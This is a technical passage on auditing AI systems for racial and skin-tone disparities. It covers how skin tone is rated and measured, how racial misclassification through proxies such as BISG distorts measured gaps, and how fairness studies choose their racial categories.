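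A hiring system that processes only written applications receives no data on applicants' skin colour, but it may still respond to their surnames, schools or neighbourhoods. An auditor who grouped applicants by skin tone might find a gap in outcomes, but would need those other data to work out how the system produced it.

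## How reliable are skin-tone ratings and measurements?

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites several researchers who consider skin tone a more technically meaningful basis than race for auditing images. Skin tone can help an auditor only if different people and instruments record roughly the same tone for the same person. How closely they agree depends partly on what they are meant to record.

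Suppose the photograph in the warehouse worker's personnel file is overexposed. A colorimeter, which shines its own light on the skin, would record the colour of his skin. Software that reads the photograph's pixels would record a lighter colour. A clerk looking at the photograph might allow for the exposure, but the worker's hair and features could also affect how dark he seems to the clerk. People call all three results "skin tone", but a result that is accurate for one purpose can be wrong for another.

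Even experts can judge different things when they rate skin tone. In a pilot for *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) found that photographers judged the skin they could see and corrected for the lighting, while dermatologists were more likely to try to infer the colour of the skin under the person's clothes. That makes sense for a doctor, but the researchers wanted skin tone as people perceive it socially, so they recruited photographers.

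### How closely raters agree

For their main study, Schumann and colleagues used 1,515 photographs of 19 people, who together covered all ten shades of the Monk Skin Tone scale (MST). Five paid annotators in each of India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana rated each photograph, for a total of 25 ratings per image. Monk himself, who co-wrote the study, chose the intended shade for each person.

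They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

V_between is the variance in skin tone between people, and V_within is the variance among ratings of the same person. An ICC of 1 means every rater gives a person the same shade. Within each country, the ICC per subject was between 0.86 and 0.94.

Raters can reach a high ICC even if they seldom choose the same shade. If the people are spread evenly over ten shades, V_between is 8.25. If ratings of the same person typically vary by a full shade, V_within is 1 and the ICC is 8.25 / 9.25 = 0.89. If the same raters judged only people spread evenly over shades 3, 4 and 5, V_between would be 0.67 and the ICC would fall to 0.40. An auditor whose data contain mostly mid-toned people should expect a lower ICC than the published figures.

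An ICC calculated within one country also can't detect a difference between countries. Suppose annotators in one country all rate three people 2, 5 and 8, and annotators in another all rate them 3, 6 and 9. Agreement within each country is perfect, although the second group rates every person one shade darker. Schumann and colleagues found statistically significant differences between regions, but these were modest on average, with each region's median ratings typically less than one shade from Monk's.

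Their comparison of professional photographers, five in India and five in the United States, is weaker evidence. The two groups' ratings differed significantly on three of 36 images, when chance alone would produce about two. Two of the three images showed the same person, whom the Indian photographers rated at shades 3 to 5 and the Americans at 5 to 7.

When Schumann and colleagues pooled the annotators from all five countries, the median rating was within one shade of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people. They advise auditors to collect ten ratings per image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three. Five may be enough if the lighting is good. Pooling makes the result less dependent on any one region, but the median still depends on which regions the auditor includes. Because Monk's ratings are not instrument readings, the study shows that annotators can use the scale as he intended,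 but not that they can measure skin.

Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, collected a larger dataset of 42,313 photographs of 3,564 people. One expert gave each person a single MST label, and two others independently labelled 1,000 of them, 100 from each shade. On average, two annotators chose the same shade for 38.8% of people and were within one shade for 88%. Random guessing would give about 10% and 28%.

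Matias and colleagues also report an ICC of 0.939, which looks much better than 38.8% but describes much the same result. If each rater's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.7 shades, the ICC is 0.94, and two raters would choose the same shade about 37% of the time and be within one shade about 85% of the time. If an auditor divides people into light and dark groups, raters will therefore often disagree about people near the cut-off but rarely about those far from it.

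Raters can also agree on who is darker than whom but disagree about how dark everyone is. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* (Cu, Dundas and colleagues, 2025), three annotators rated photographs of 90 hospital patients in San Francisco. Each annotator was consistent from one attempt to the next, and all three annotators' ratings put the patients in a similar order. On the MST, Kendall's W, which measures agreement on ranking from 0 to 1, was 0.85. But Krippendorff's alpha, which also depends on the shades they chose, was 0.41. Using a different annotator might therefore hardly change a rank correlation between skin tone and some outcome, but it could greatly change the number of patients in a "dark" group.

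Cu and colleagues report that annotators rated patients closer to the middle of the scale than the patients rated themselves. Part of this pattern may be a statistical artefact, because the researchers compared each patient's self-rating with the difference between the annotators' rating and that self-rating. If a patient picks too dark a shade by mistake, the self-rating goes up and the difference goes down, so random mistakes by patients would produce the same pattern. The patients also rated themselves without a mirror or photograph.

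### Ratings compared with a colorimeter

Cook and colleagues checked ratings against measured skin colour, which none of those studies did. In one study, 1,857 volunteers rated their own skin. In another, 1,645 volunteers rated photographs of eight other people, four Black and four white, each photographed with three cameras. Raters used either the MST or the researchers' own ten-shade colorimetric scale.

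Cook and colleagues used regression to estimate how much other factors affected the ratings when measured lightness was the same. They converted each effect into units of lightness (L*). The volunteers' skin ranged from about 30 to 70 L*, so an effect of 10 units is a quarter of the range.

| Comparison at equal measured lightness | MST | Colorimetric scale |
|---|---|---|
| Black person in the photograph rated darker than white person | 17.6 | 13.3 |
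| White rater chooses darker shade than Black rater | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Darkest camera leads to darker rating than lightest camera | 5.1 | 5.7 |

The race of the person in the photograph had by far the largest effect, equivalent to about two shades on either scale. The effect appeared among Asian, Black, Hispanic and white raters. Race had a smaller effect on self-ratings. White volunteers rated their own skin lighter than Black volunteers with equally light skin rated theirs, by the equivalent of 8.6 units on the MST and 6.0 on the colorimetric scale.

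The exact size of the effect in photographs is uncertain, despite the large number of raters. Only the lighter Black subjects and the darker white subjects had similar measured lightness, so the direct comparison includes only two pairs of people, and other faces could show a larger or smaller effect. The direction of the effect is more certain, because Levin and Banaji, whose experiment Cook and colleagues cite, had already found that perceived race affects how light a greyscale face looks.

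Raters handled differences between cameras much better. The same faces were about 23 units darker in one camera's pictures than in another's, but the ratings shifted by only 5 or 6 units. Raters evidently noticed the exposure and corrected for roughly three quarters of the difference. Human ratings are therefore a better guide to skin tone than raw pixels when cameras vary, but the raters' perceptions of race also affect them.

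Cook and colleagues conclude that more raters, and more diverse ones, will not remove this bias, since it remained with about 250 diverse raters per image. Schumann and colleagues had recommended diverse raters because the raters' pooled ratings came close to Monk's. Both results can be right, because averaging removes errors that differ from rater to rater but leaves an error that everyone shares. If Monk and the annotators all perceive Black faces as darker than an instrument would record them, their ratings can agree closely and still differ from the instrument's measurements.

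#### Is the colorimetric scale better?

The colorimetric scale performed better than the MST on most of the researchers' tests. Its smaller steps let raters record finer differences. When people rated their own skin, one step corresponded to 4.9 units of lightness, compared with 7.4 on the MST and 14.7 on the Fitzpatrick scale. Raters judging photographs also agreed more closely when they used the colorimetric scale, with ICCs of 0.90 to 0.92, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for the MST. The MST's five lightest shades were a particularly poor match for the measured skin of the people who chose them.

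The colour match arises partly because the researchers made the colorimetric scale from their own laboratory's earlier skin readings. Race moved ratings by nearly the same number of shades on both scales, 2.2 on the colorimetric scale and 2.1 on the MST. The effect looks smaller on the colorimetric scale when converted to lightness units because each of its shades covers fewer of them. An auditor who switches to the colorimetric scale would get a finer record of lightness, but two equally light people of different races could still be rated two shades apart.

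The scale's on-screen background also affects ratings. People rated their own skin 0.7 shades lighter on the MST and 1.1 shades lighter on the colorimetric scale when the background was white instead of grey. An auditor can fix this by giving every annotator the same grey background.

### Labels from software

Software can label millions of images without fatigue, but simple methods based on pixel colour do badly on ordinary photographs. Schumann and colleagues matched the average colour of the skin pixels to the nearest MST shade. The program that picked out skin missed parts of faces, especially dark ones, and included some of the background. Even when the researchers drew boxes around clear skin by hand, the shades were inaccurate. Matias and colleagues tested an existing pixel-based program, which chose the right shade 12% of the time and came within one shade 28% of the time, about the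 same as guessing.

Medical close-ups have the same problem, even when taken with purpose-built cameras. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated the individual typology angle (ITA) from images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. They found almost no agreement with a colorimeter, with ICCs between 0.00 and 0.19 depending on the lighting. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) reports that Kalb and colleagues had earlier found substantial discrepancies among four methods of estimating skin colour from such images.

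SkinToneNet, a model that Matias and colleagues trained on their own dataset, does better. It chose the same shade as the human label for 43% of new images and came within one shade for 87%, which is about as close as a second person would come. On a different collection, FACET, the figures fell to 27% and 70%, so an auditor should check the model against human ratings before using it on new kinds of images.

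A model that classifies skin tone can look far more accurate than it is when photographs of the same person appear in both the training and test data. When Matias and colleagues divided their data this way, the model averaged 90% exact accuracy across the shades, but only 36% on people it had never seen. It had apparently learned to recognise individuals or backgrounds rather than skin tone.

SkinToneNet also worked better with the whole photograph than with only the skin. Matias and colleagues suggest that the surroundings help the model adjust for lighting, much as they help people. But the whole photograph also includes hair and facial features that may indicate race. Their maps of which parts of the image influence the model highlight mainly the face and nearby skin, so the model is less likely to be using the background as a shortcut, but it could still be using facial features that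 indicate race. The human annotators were told to ignore race, but without colorimeter readings nobody can tell how well they did so, and a model trained on their labels could have learned any remaining bias.

Auditors who use general-purpose models to rate skin tone from images have to interpret the models' answers. *TrueSkin* (2025) tested several such models, including LLaMA 3.2 and Qwen 2.5-VL, and found that they often gave long, ambiguous answers. The researchers asked for a single word and then mapped it to one of six labels. Newer models may follow instructions better, but anyone who converts a word such as "tan" into a scale category still has to decide where that category begins and ends.

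When a person and software rate the same skin tone differently, it isn't always clear which is wrong. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) compared computed Monk Skin Tone (MST) shades with 45 people's ratings of themselves, using photographs taken in controlled light. The researchers attribute the mismatches to human bias and visual ambiguity, but they also say that Monk's reference colours come from uncalibrated lighting, so the computed shades could be wrong too.

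### How far instruments agree

Readings from one instrument are very repeatable. Weir and colleagues took three colorimeter readings at each of 502 body sites and found an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.98. Two raters using the Monk Skin Tone (MST) scale in person also agreed fairly well, with a weighted kappa of 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But when one of them later rated the same skin from photographs taken in white light, the ratings were on average 0.7 shades lighter than in person.

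Two instruments can each be repeatable and still give very different readings. In *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026) measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial devices, the Delfin SkinColorCatch and the Nix Spectro 2. Each device gave nearly the same reading twice, with ICCs of 0.99 and 0.97, and their ITA values were strongly correlated. But the Nix values were 36° lower on average, enough to move many people into a much darker class. In the most extreme case, the Nix put someone who reported the lightest skin type in the darkest ITA class.

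The choice of device could decide whether a medical study meets a diversity requirement. Draft US guidance for pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, calls for at least 12.5% of test participants to have an ITA below −50°. Two of the 52 people (4%) met that definition when measured with the Delfin and nine (17%) with the Nix, so the group would meet the requirement only with the Nix.

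Some instruments agree better than this. Lipnick, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts*, measured 262 people with both the Delfin and a laboratory-grade Konica Minolta device, and the two sets of ITA values had indistinguishable distributions. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues also cite earlier reports of dark readings from Nix devices, so the Nix is the more likely source of the discrepancy. But they tested only one unit of each device. Redness readings from the two devices were only weakly correlated, at 0.36, so auditors comparing hue across studies should be especially careful about mixing instruments.

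Readings also vary with the part of the body measured and the date. Lipnick and colleagues found an average ITA of 10° on the forehead and 27° on the inner upper arm, which gets less sun. Among people who returned on other days, typically months later, readings varied by an average of 12°. Either difference can move a person into another ITA class even when the instrument works correctly.

### Does skin tone avoid the dispute over race?

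Even with a reliable instrument, someone has to decide which readings count as dark. Lipnick and colleagues applied several definitions of dark skin to the same 789 adults.

| Definition of "dark" | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick types V and VI, judged by eye | 26% |
| Self-identified as Black or African American | 23% |
| Three darkest MST shades | 16% |
| ITA below −30° | 14% |
| ITA below −50° | 7% |

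The two ITA definitions use the same readings, but one produces a dark group twice as large as the other. Lipnick and colleagues favour the stricter cut-off because the usual one lets a study count many moderately dark people as dark while including few of the darkest. That is a reasonable argument about whom a medical device might fail, but using ITA still replaces the dispute over who is pardo with one over who is dark. Auditors can at least state the ITA boundary exactly and apply it the same way to everyone.

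Ratings by eye also partly reflect race. In the photographs of eight people that Cook and colleagues used, average MST ratings put every white person on the lighter side of shade 5 and every Black person on the darker side, although some of the Black and white people had equally light skin. An auditor who divided these people by skin tone at shade 5 would get the same groups as one who divided them by race.

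A colorimeter avoids the bias in human ratings, but it can't record how others see a person, which is sometimes what a researcher needs. *Skin and Bones*, a study of what makes a face look typical of a racial group, used ratings of skin tone instead of objective measurements for this reason. If an employer treats a Black applicant as darker than an equally light white applicant, a colorimeter gives both the same value, and the biased ratings are closer to what the employer sees.

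## What does misclassification do to a measured gap?

When an observer or software assigns people to different groups from the ones they chose for themselves, the effect on a measured gap depends on how many people were reassigned and how the AI system treated them. An auditor who knows only how many were reassigned can be wrong about the size of the gap and even about which group does worse.

Suppose a system assesses 500 people who identify as white and 500 who identify as non-white. It makes errors on 20 people in the first group (4%) and 60 in the second (12%), so by self-identification the non-white error rate is 8 percentage points higher. Observers then classify the same people from photographs. They label 100 of the people who identify as non-white as white, and label everyone else the way they identify themselves.

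The observers' white group has 600 people and their non-white group has 400. The gap between these groups depends on how many of the 60 errors fell on the 100 people who moved.

| Errors among the 100 | White error rate | Non-white error rate | Gap by observer classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 15.0% | +11.7 points |
| 4 | 4.0% | 14.0% | +10.0 |
| 12 | 5.3% | 12.0% | +6.7 |
| 28 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0 |
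| 60 | 13.3% | 0.0% | −13.3 |

The gap by self-identification is 8 points in every row. If the 100 misclassified people account for 12 errors, their error rate matches that of the non-white group they leave, so the non-white rate stays at 12% while the white rate rises. If they account for 4 errors, their rate matches that of the white group they join, so the white rate stays at 4%. The rate for the remaining 400 non-white people rises to 14%, because the people who left had a lower error rate than the rest of the group. Above 28 errors, the gap changes sign. An auditor who doesn't know how many errors the 100 people account for can say only that the gap is between +11.7 and −13.3 points.

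### When a gap has to shrink

A group's error rate is the average of the rates of the people placed in it, weighted by their numbers. If the people who change groups are typical of the group they leave, this leads to a simple rule. Let p be the share of the observed white group who identify as non-white, and q the share of the observed non-white group who identify as white. Then

measured gap = original gap × (1 − p − q).

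In the example, p is 100/600 and q is 0, so the measured gap falls from 8 points to 6.7. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) derives the same rule for software that guesses which of two races each person belongs to. In that case, the rule applies to people who live in the same place, provided that names don't predict the outcome among people of the same race there. If the software always picks the likelier race, p and q are each at most one half, so the measured gap can shrink to zero but can't reverse.

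Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, extend the rule to any number of groups. They use a confusion matrix C, which treats one classification as true. Its entry C_jk is the probability that someone truly in group k gets label j. If n lists the true group sizes and β the true group averages, the averages of the labelled groups are approximately

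β̃ ≈ diag(Cn)⁻¹ C(n·β).

Here n·β multiplies each group's size by its average, which gives the error counts, 20 and 60. With whites listed first, the example becomes

C = [1, 0.2; 0, 0.8], Cn = (600, 400), C(n·β) = (32, 48).

Dividing the errors by the people gives 32/600 = 5.3% and 48/400 = 12%, the same as the row with 12 errors. The formula assumes that people who leave a group take a proportional share of its errors with them, so it can only produce this row.

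Xin and colleagues also prove that misclassification can't increase the overall spread of the group averages if, for every pair of groups, equal numbers of people are misclassified in each direction. The gap between two groups can still grow. Suppose the error rate is 4% for brancos and 12% for both pardos and pretos, all three groups are the same size, and a tenth of the brancos swap labels with a tenth of the pardos. The measured rate for pardos falls to 11.2%, while the rate for pretos stays at 12%. An auditor would find a higher error rate for pretos than for pardos, although the two rates are equal under the original labels.

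### Guessing race from a surname and an address

Much of the research on misclassified race comes from American lending, where companies generally may not ask applicants for car loans or credit cards about their race. Regulators have instead used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which supported a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally. It estimates the probability that a person with surname s who lives in area g belongs to racial group r:

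P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′), summing over all groups r′.

The first term, P(r | s), is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, taken from a census table. The second, P(g | r), is the share of the group's whole population that lives in the area. For example, in a country with only two groups, the holders of a surname might be 60% white and 40% Black, and one in 10,000 white people and five in 10,000 Black people might live in the area. The probabilities that someone with that surname in that area is white or Black are then in proportion to 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. The probability that the person is Black is therefore 2.0 / 2.6, or 77%.

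This calculation assumes that surname and address are independent among people of the same race. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) gives reasons to doubt that. Relatives often live near each other, and the census tables put people of Indian and Chinese descent in one group, though they have different surnames and tend to live in different areas.

BISG's mistakes also follow a social pattern. *STRATA* (2025) puts BISG's error rate at 15.1% among Florida voters and cites research by Argyle and Barber, who found that it often labels members of minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white. If affluence also affects the outcome, the people it mislabels won't be typical of their own group.

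Better guesses would help. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, reports that language models were up to 84.7% accurate on samples balanced by race, compared with 68.2% for BISG. But an auditor can't tell from an accuracy figure how misclassification changed the measured gap. In the example above, the observers agree with self-identification 90% of the time in every row of the table, while the gap ranges from +11.7 to −13.3 points.

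### Labels or probabilities

An auditor can estimate a gap from BISG's probabilities in two ways. The thresholded method assigns a person to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off, such as 50% or 80%, and drops everyone else. The weighted method splits each person across groups by probability, so the person in the BISG example counts as 0.77 of a person in the Black average and 0.23 in the white average.

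*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) compares the two methods. In its invented examples, a rich neighbourhood has 70 residents from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. The auditor knows only where people live, so the thresholded method labels everyone as a member of their neighbourhood's majority group. The first two columns of figures in the table are from the paper, and the last follows from its definition of the weighted method.

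| Lending policy | True approval gap | Thresholded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the rich area and nobody in the poor one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Approve 70% of the advantaged and 80% of the disadvantaged in the rich area, 20% and 30% in the poor one | 10 | 46 | 18 |

Under the first policy, the 30 disadvantaged people in the rich area all get loans, but the auditor counts them as advantaged. The 30 advantaged people in the poor area get none, and the auditor counts them as disadvantaged. Both mistakes enlarge the measured gap because the neighbourhood determines both the auditor's label and who gets a loan.

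The weighted method is exact if people with the same surname and address have the same chance of approval whatever their race. This condition holds when the auditor studies a model and the proxy variables include everything the model uses. Otherwise the condition is strong because it rules out discrimination between neighbours. If a lender favours white applicants over Black applicants on the same street, the weighted method assigns both groups the street's average approval rate and understates the gap. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) argues that the condition will usually fail because race affects so much of people's lives.

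That work instead proposes assuming that surnames don't predict the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. This assumption is often more plausible, as Chasalow and colleagues point out, but it would be a poor one for a hiring system that reads applicants' names.

Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which record applicants' self-reported race. The public data have no names, so the researchers inferred race from the racial make-up of each census tract, a small area used for counting the population. The thresholded method overestimated how far Black and Hispanic approval rates fell below white rates, and the weighted method underestimated it.

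Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. The Black and Hispanic applicants who kept their labels lived in the most segregated tracts, where their approval rates were lower than elsewhere. The lowest cut-off gave the smallest error, but only because two biases partly cancelled out, which might not happen in other data.

Running both methods isn't a safe way to bound the true gap. The gap lay between the two results for Black and Hispanic applicants, but both methods overestimate it under the second invented policy.

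Best-guess labels can also distort estimates of group size. In Florida's voter file, Chasalow and colleagues found that assigning each voter their most likely race overstated the white share by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by 1.4 points.

### Car insurance in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues measured the effect of these errors on insurance prices. They used a version of BISG that also uses first names to estimate the race of 1,851,858 registered voters in 100 North Carolina postcodes, all of whom had stated their race. They assigned each voter the average monthly premium for a standard driver of the same age group and sex in the same postcode.

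The software's best guess matched the voter's own answer for 81% of all voters but only 65% of Black voters, and it labelled 32% of Black voters white. Xin and colleagues report a higher figure for the Black group, 73.9%, because they measure the share of people labelled Black who identified as Black. The software labelled 140,072 Black voters white and 82,036 white voters Black, yet they describe the errors between the two groups as comparatively balanced.

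The next table shows how many more dollars per month each group paid than white voters. The middle column assigns each voter the average premium of their self-identified group, then regroups voters by the software's labels, which isolates the effect of mixing the groups. The last column uses each voter's actual premium instead.

| Group | Self-identification | Mixing alone | Software's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
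| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Others | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

About 22% of the voters the software labelled Black were white, which lowers that group's average, and 11% of those it labelled white were Black, which raises the other group's average. This mixing would have cut the Black–white gap by 36% if the mislabelled voters had been typical of the groups they identified with. But the gap measured with the software's labels was 29% larger than the gap by self-identification, so those voters were evidently far from typical.

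Where voters live explains much of this. For every 100 Black voters a postcode had above the number expected from the overall rate, the software's overcount of Black voters rose by about 22. (Xin and colleagues define this error with the opposite sign, but their totals fit only this reading.) Premiums were also higher in postcodes with more Black voters. White voters mislabelled as Black therefore tended to live where premiums were higher, and Black voters mislabelled as white where they were lower, much as in the first invented lending policy.

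The test overstates the link between race and price through place, because the assigned premiums vary only by postcode, age and sex. The 29% is therefore a poor guide to the error in an audit of a real insurer, though real insurers also price by place. With controls for age, sex and the postcode's income, poverty and unemployment, the Black–white gap still differed between the two sets of labels, at $1.74 by self-identification and $2.27 by the software. For the other groups, the difference was 5% or less.

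### Bounds instead of a single answer

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, work out what an auditor can establish without assuming how race and outcomes are related. The auditor has decisions and addresses in one dataset, and addresses and race in another, but can't match individuals. Suppose a share a of an area's residents are non-white and the system makes errors about a share e. The share who are non-white and also suffer an error must lie between

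max(0, a + e − 1) and min(a, e).

Combining these limits across areas gives the narrowest range of gaps that the data allow. Suppose two areas have 500 people each, with 20 errors in the first and 60 in the second. If the first is 90% white and the second 90% non-white, the gap in error rates could be anywhere from 16 percentage points against non-whites to 12 points against whites. If the areas are 98% white and 98% non-white, the gap must be between 4 and 12 points against non-whites.

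Some values in a wide range are far-fetched. For the gap to be 12 points against whites, the system would have to be wrong about every white person in the second area. An auditor with evidence against that can narrow the range, but the conclusion then depends on that evidence.

Kallus and colleagues tried the method on 14,903 mortgage applications, inferring race from the applicant's county, income or both. Every range included the true gap, but also included zero. County predicts race only roughly, and the data had no surnames, so BISG might have given narrower ranges.

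The researchers got a clearer answer for 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner. They built a model that recommended a high or low dose, then asked how often it recognised patients who needed a high one. Genetic variants that help predict both race and the right dose narrowed the range of possible gaps enough to show that the model recognised this need less often in Asian patients than in others. The researchers could not tell whether it recognised the need more often in white or Black patients.

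The ranges also depend on accurate racial shares. If the racial makeup of loan applicants in an area differs from that of its residents, census figures will give the wrong limits.

### Can surnames and addresses stand in for race in Brazil?

A Brazilian surname usually reveals little about race. Monasterio (2017), in *Surnames and ancestry in Brazil*, classified the surnames of 46.8 million formal workers and found that 88.1% had a last or only surname of Spanish or Portuguese origin. Five surnames, led by Silva and Santos, accounted for 45% of the records. Monasterio considers surnames unsuitable for identifying Afro-Brazilian or Indigenous ancestry, because people from both groups were forced to take Iberian names. Surnames can identify descendants of Japanese, Italian, German or East European immigrants, but these descendants are a minority of workers.

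When a surname carries no information about race, the first term in the BISG formula is the same for everyone, and the result is the racial make-up of the area. Brazil also seems to lack the table of surnames by race that BISG needs, which Chasalow and colleagues say rarely exists outside the United States. Their own method replaces the table with lists of names typical of each group, but no such list could distinguish a pardo person named Silva from a branco person with the same name. Dasanaike's language models matched known population shares in several countries "where naming conventions are distinctive", but they were not tested on Brazil.

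In *An experiment on the mechanisms of racial bias in ML-based credit scoring*, Vilarino and Vicente (2020) built an experimental model that predicted whether borrowers would default. It used 98,698 records from 2017 and 2018, with ten pieces of information about each person, including the first three digits of the postal code. The records did not include race.

They calculated how much the postal code raised or lowered each prediction, averaged this effect by postal area, and compared it with the share of residents who had identified as non-white in the 2010 census. The correlation was 83%. Replacing the postal code with that non-white share produced an almost identical model. They also took people in São Paulo state, where 36% of residents were non-white, and changed their postal codes to ones in Bahia, where 78% were. This lowered the credit scores of 99.8% of those people.

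Vilarino and Vicente then compared error rates across Brazil's five regions. At any cut-off for the score, the model wrongly predicted default more often for people in the North, Northeast and Central-West, where most residents are non-white, than for people in the whiter South and Southeast. This is good evidence of a gap by region, but a model that penalised poor regional economies could produce the same pattern. Because they had no data on individuals' race, they could not test whether non-white borrowers fared worse than white borrowers in the same region.

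A regional gap is also a poor guide to the size of a racial gap. Suppose the false positive rate is 30% in the Northeast, where 71% of people identify as non-white, and 20% in the Southeast, where 43% do. If the model treats white and non-white people alike within each region, and the regions have equal numbers of borrowers, the 10-point regional gap implies a racial gap of just under 3 points. Using smaller areas would separate the groups better, but the weighted method would still miss any difference in treatment between neighbours.

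### When neither label is the true one

An auditor who knows the confusion matrix can try to reverse the mixing. In the original example, observers classify 80% of self-identified non-whites as non-white. If that group has 48 errors, dividing by 0.8 recovers the original 60 and restores the 8-point gap. But if the 100 people whom observers moved to the white group had only 4 errors, the observers' non-white group has 56. Dividing by 0.8 then gives 70 errors, which leaves 10 for the white group and produces a gap of 12 points, further from 8 than the measured gap of 10.

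Even a correction that recovers the 8 points is useful only if the auditor wants the gap by self-identification. Xin and colleagues warn that using proxy labels changes the estimand, the quantity a study sets out to estimate. BISG is only a way of guessing self-identification, so it usually makes sense to treat a mismatch as a mistake. An employer's view of a worker's race is different, because the employer may act on it.

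In the row with 4 errors, the system makes errors on 4% of the people observers see as white, whatever those people call themselves, and on 14% of everyone else. If the harm results from being seen as non-white, the correct gap is 10 points. Adjusting it to 8 would count 100 people who escaped the harm as part of the group that suffered it.

In Brazilian employment records, Sant'Anna and colleagues found a pay gap of 16.3% when workers were grouped by self-identification, and the gap was 14.8% when they were grouped by employers' labels. The mixing rule predicts that the second gap would be only about 7% if employers' labels were merely an error-prone copy of self-identification. An auditor who used the same rule to "correct" the 14.8% figure would report a gap of about 33%, twice the gap by self-identification.

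## Do audits of face and medical AI change when the categories change?

In theory, reclassifying people can shrink, widen or reverse a measured gap between groups. It is harder to tell how often this happens in real audits of AI systems, because researchers have seldom evaluated the same system on the same people under two classifications. In the field's early years, most researchers did not explain why they chose the classification they used.

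### How fairness researchers labelled race

In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) examined 60 fairness papers that mentioned race, all published between 2018 and 2020 at FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. Only 24 named specific racial categories, and they used 14 different sets. Eleven compared Black people with white people, or used close equivalents. Eight used more than two races, with nine different lists among them. None used the exact list from the US census.

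A comparison of Black and white people doesn't settle how to classify someone with one Black and one white parent. Three of the 24 papers reported how they classified multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" group, one counted them as "other" and one left them out. Each choice could produce a different gap between groups, and readers of the other 21 papers can't tell which choice those papers made.

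Nine of the 24 papers gave a reason for their categories, and some of the reasons were purely technical. For example, certain methods accept only two groups, so researchers merged everyone who wasn't white into one group. One team had no data on race and used the first yes-or-no column in its file instead. Four papers reported results under more than one set of categories, but only one explained why.

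These habits may have improved since 2020, but *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* (Mickel, 2024) still found that researchers paid little attention to justifying their categories.

Datasets can also use the same category names for different kinds of people. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, studied four collections of face photographs that developers used to check for racial bias. All four had labels for Black, white, East Asian and South Asian people. They trained a classifier on each collection, so that it learned how that collection's annotators assigned race, and then ran all four on the same faces.

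The classifier trained on one collection, BFW, matched 90% of BFW's labels but only 72% of the labels in the other three. Khan and Fu measured agreement among the four classifiers with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.78 for Black faces, 0.73 for East Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for white. In Brazil in 1995, by contrast, interviewers and respondents agreed most often about who was branco (white) and least often about who was preto (black).

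Khan and Fu suspected that agreement about Black faces was high because the collections contained a narrow range of them. They gathered photographs of eight ethnic groups, with 27 to 49 faces in each, and ran the classifiers again. Agreement was 0.89 for Gambians but 0.58 for Ethiopians. It was also higher for Icelanders (0.94) than for Sardinians (0.49), and for Koreans (0.96) than for Filipinos (0.47).

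They conclude that each collection has its own racial system, but another of their tests makes that less certain. They split each collection into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. Classifiers trained on the same collection agreed only slightly more than classifiers trained on different ones, with average kappas 3% to 9% higher. Much of the disagreement between classifiers trained on different collections may therefore come from faces that are hard to classify under any one set of rules. But training on a third of the data probably made the classifiers less consistent, so the comparison may understate the differences between collections.

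An auditor who switched collections would be testing a somewhat different "white" group. Khan and Fu studied only the labels, so their results don't show how much a system's error rates would change.

### The same patients in coarse and fine groups

To isolate the effect of the categories, an auditor has to keep the system and the people the same and change only the grouping. The largest study to do this, *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023), used 418,000 visits by 201,000 patients to the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The patients had reported their own race, choosing either a broad option such as "Asian" or a narrower one such as "Asian - Chinese", which gave four coarse groups containing 26 finer ones.

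Movva and colleagues tested scores that predict three outcomes: admission to hospital, death or transfer to intensive care, and a return visit within three days. They used four measures of performance, giving 12 combinations of outcome and measure. In nine of the 12, the performance of the models they trained varied more among the fine groups within a coarse group than among the four coarse groups.

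When an auditor divides groups more finely, the gap between the highest and lowest error rates can widen or stay the same, but it cannot shrink. A coarse group's error rate is the weighted average of the rates of the groups inside it, so the highest rate among the finer groups is at least as high as the highest among the coarse groups, and the lowest is at least as low. Suppose a score misses 20% of serious cases among both white and Asian patients, but 15% among Chinese patients and 25% among Indian patients. The gap is zero between the coarse groups and 10 percentage points between the finer ones.

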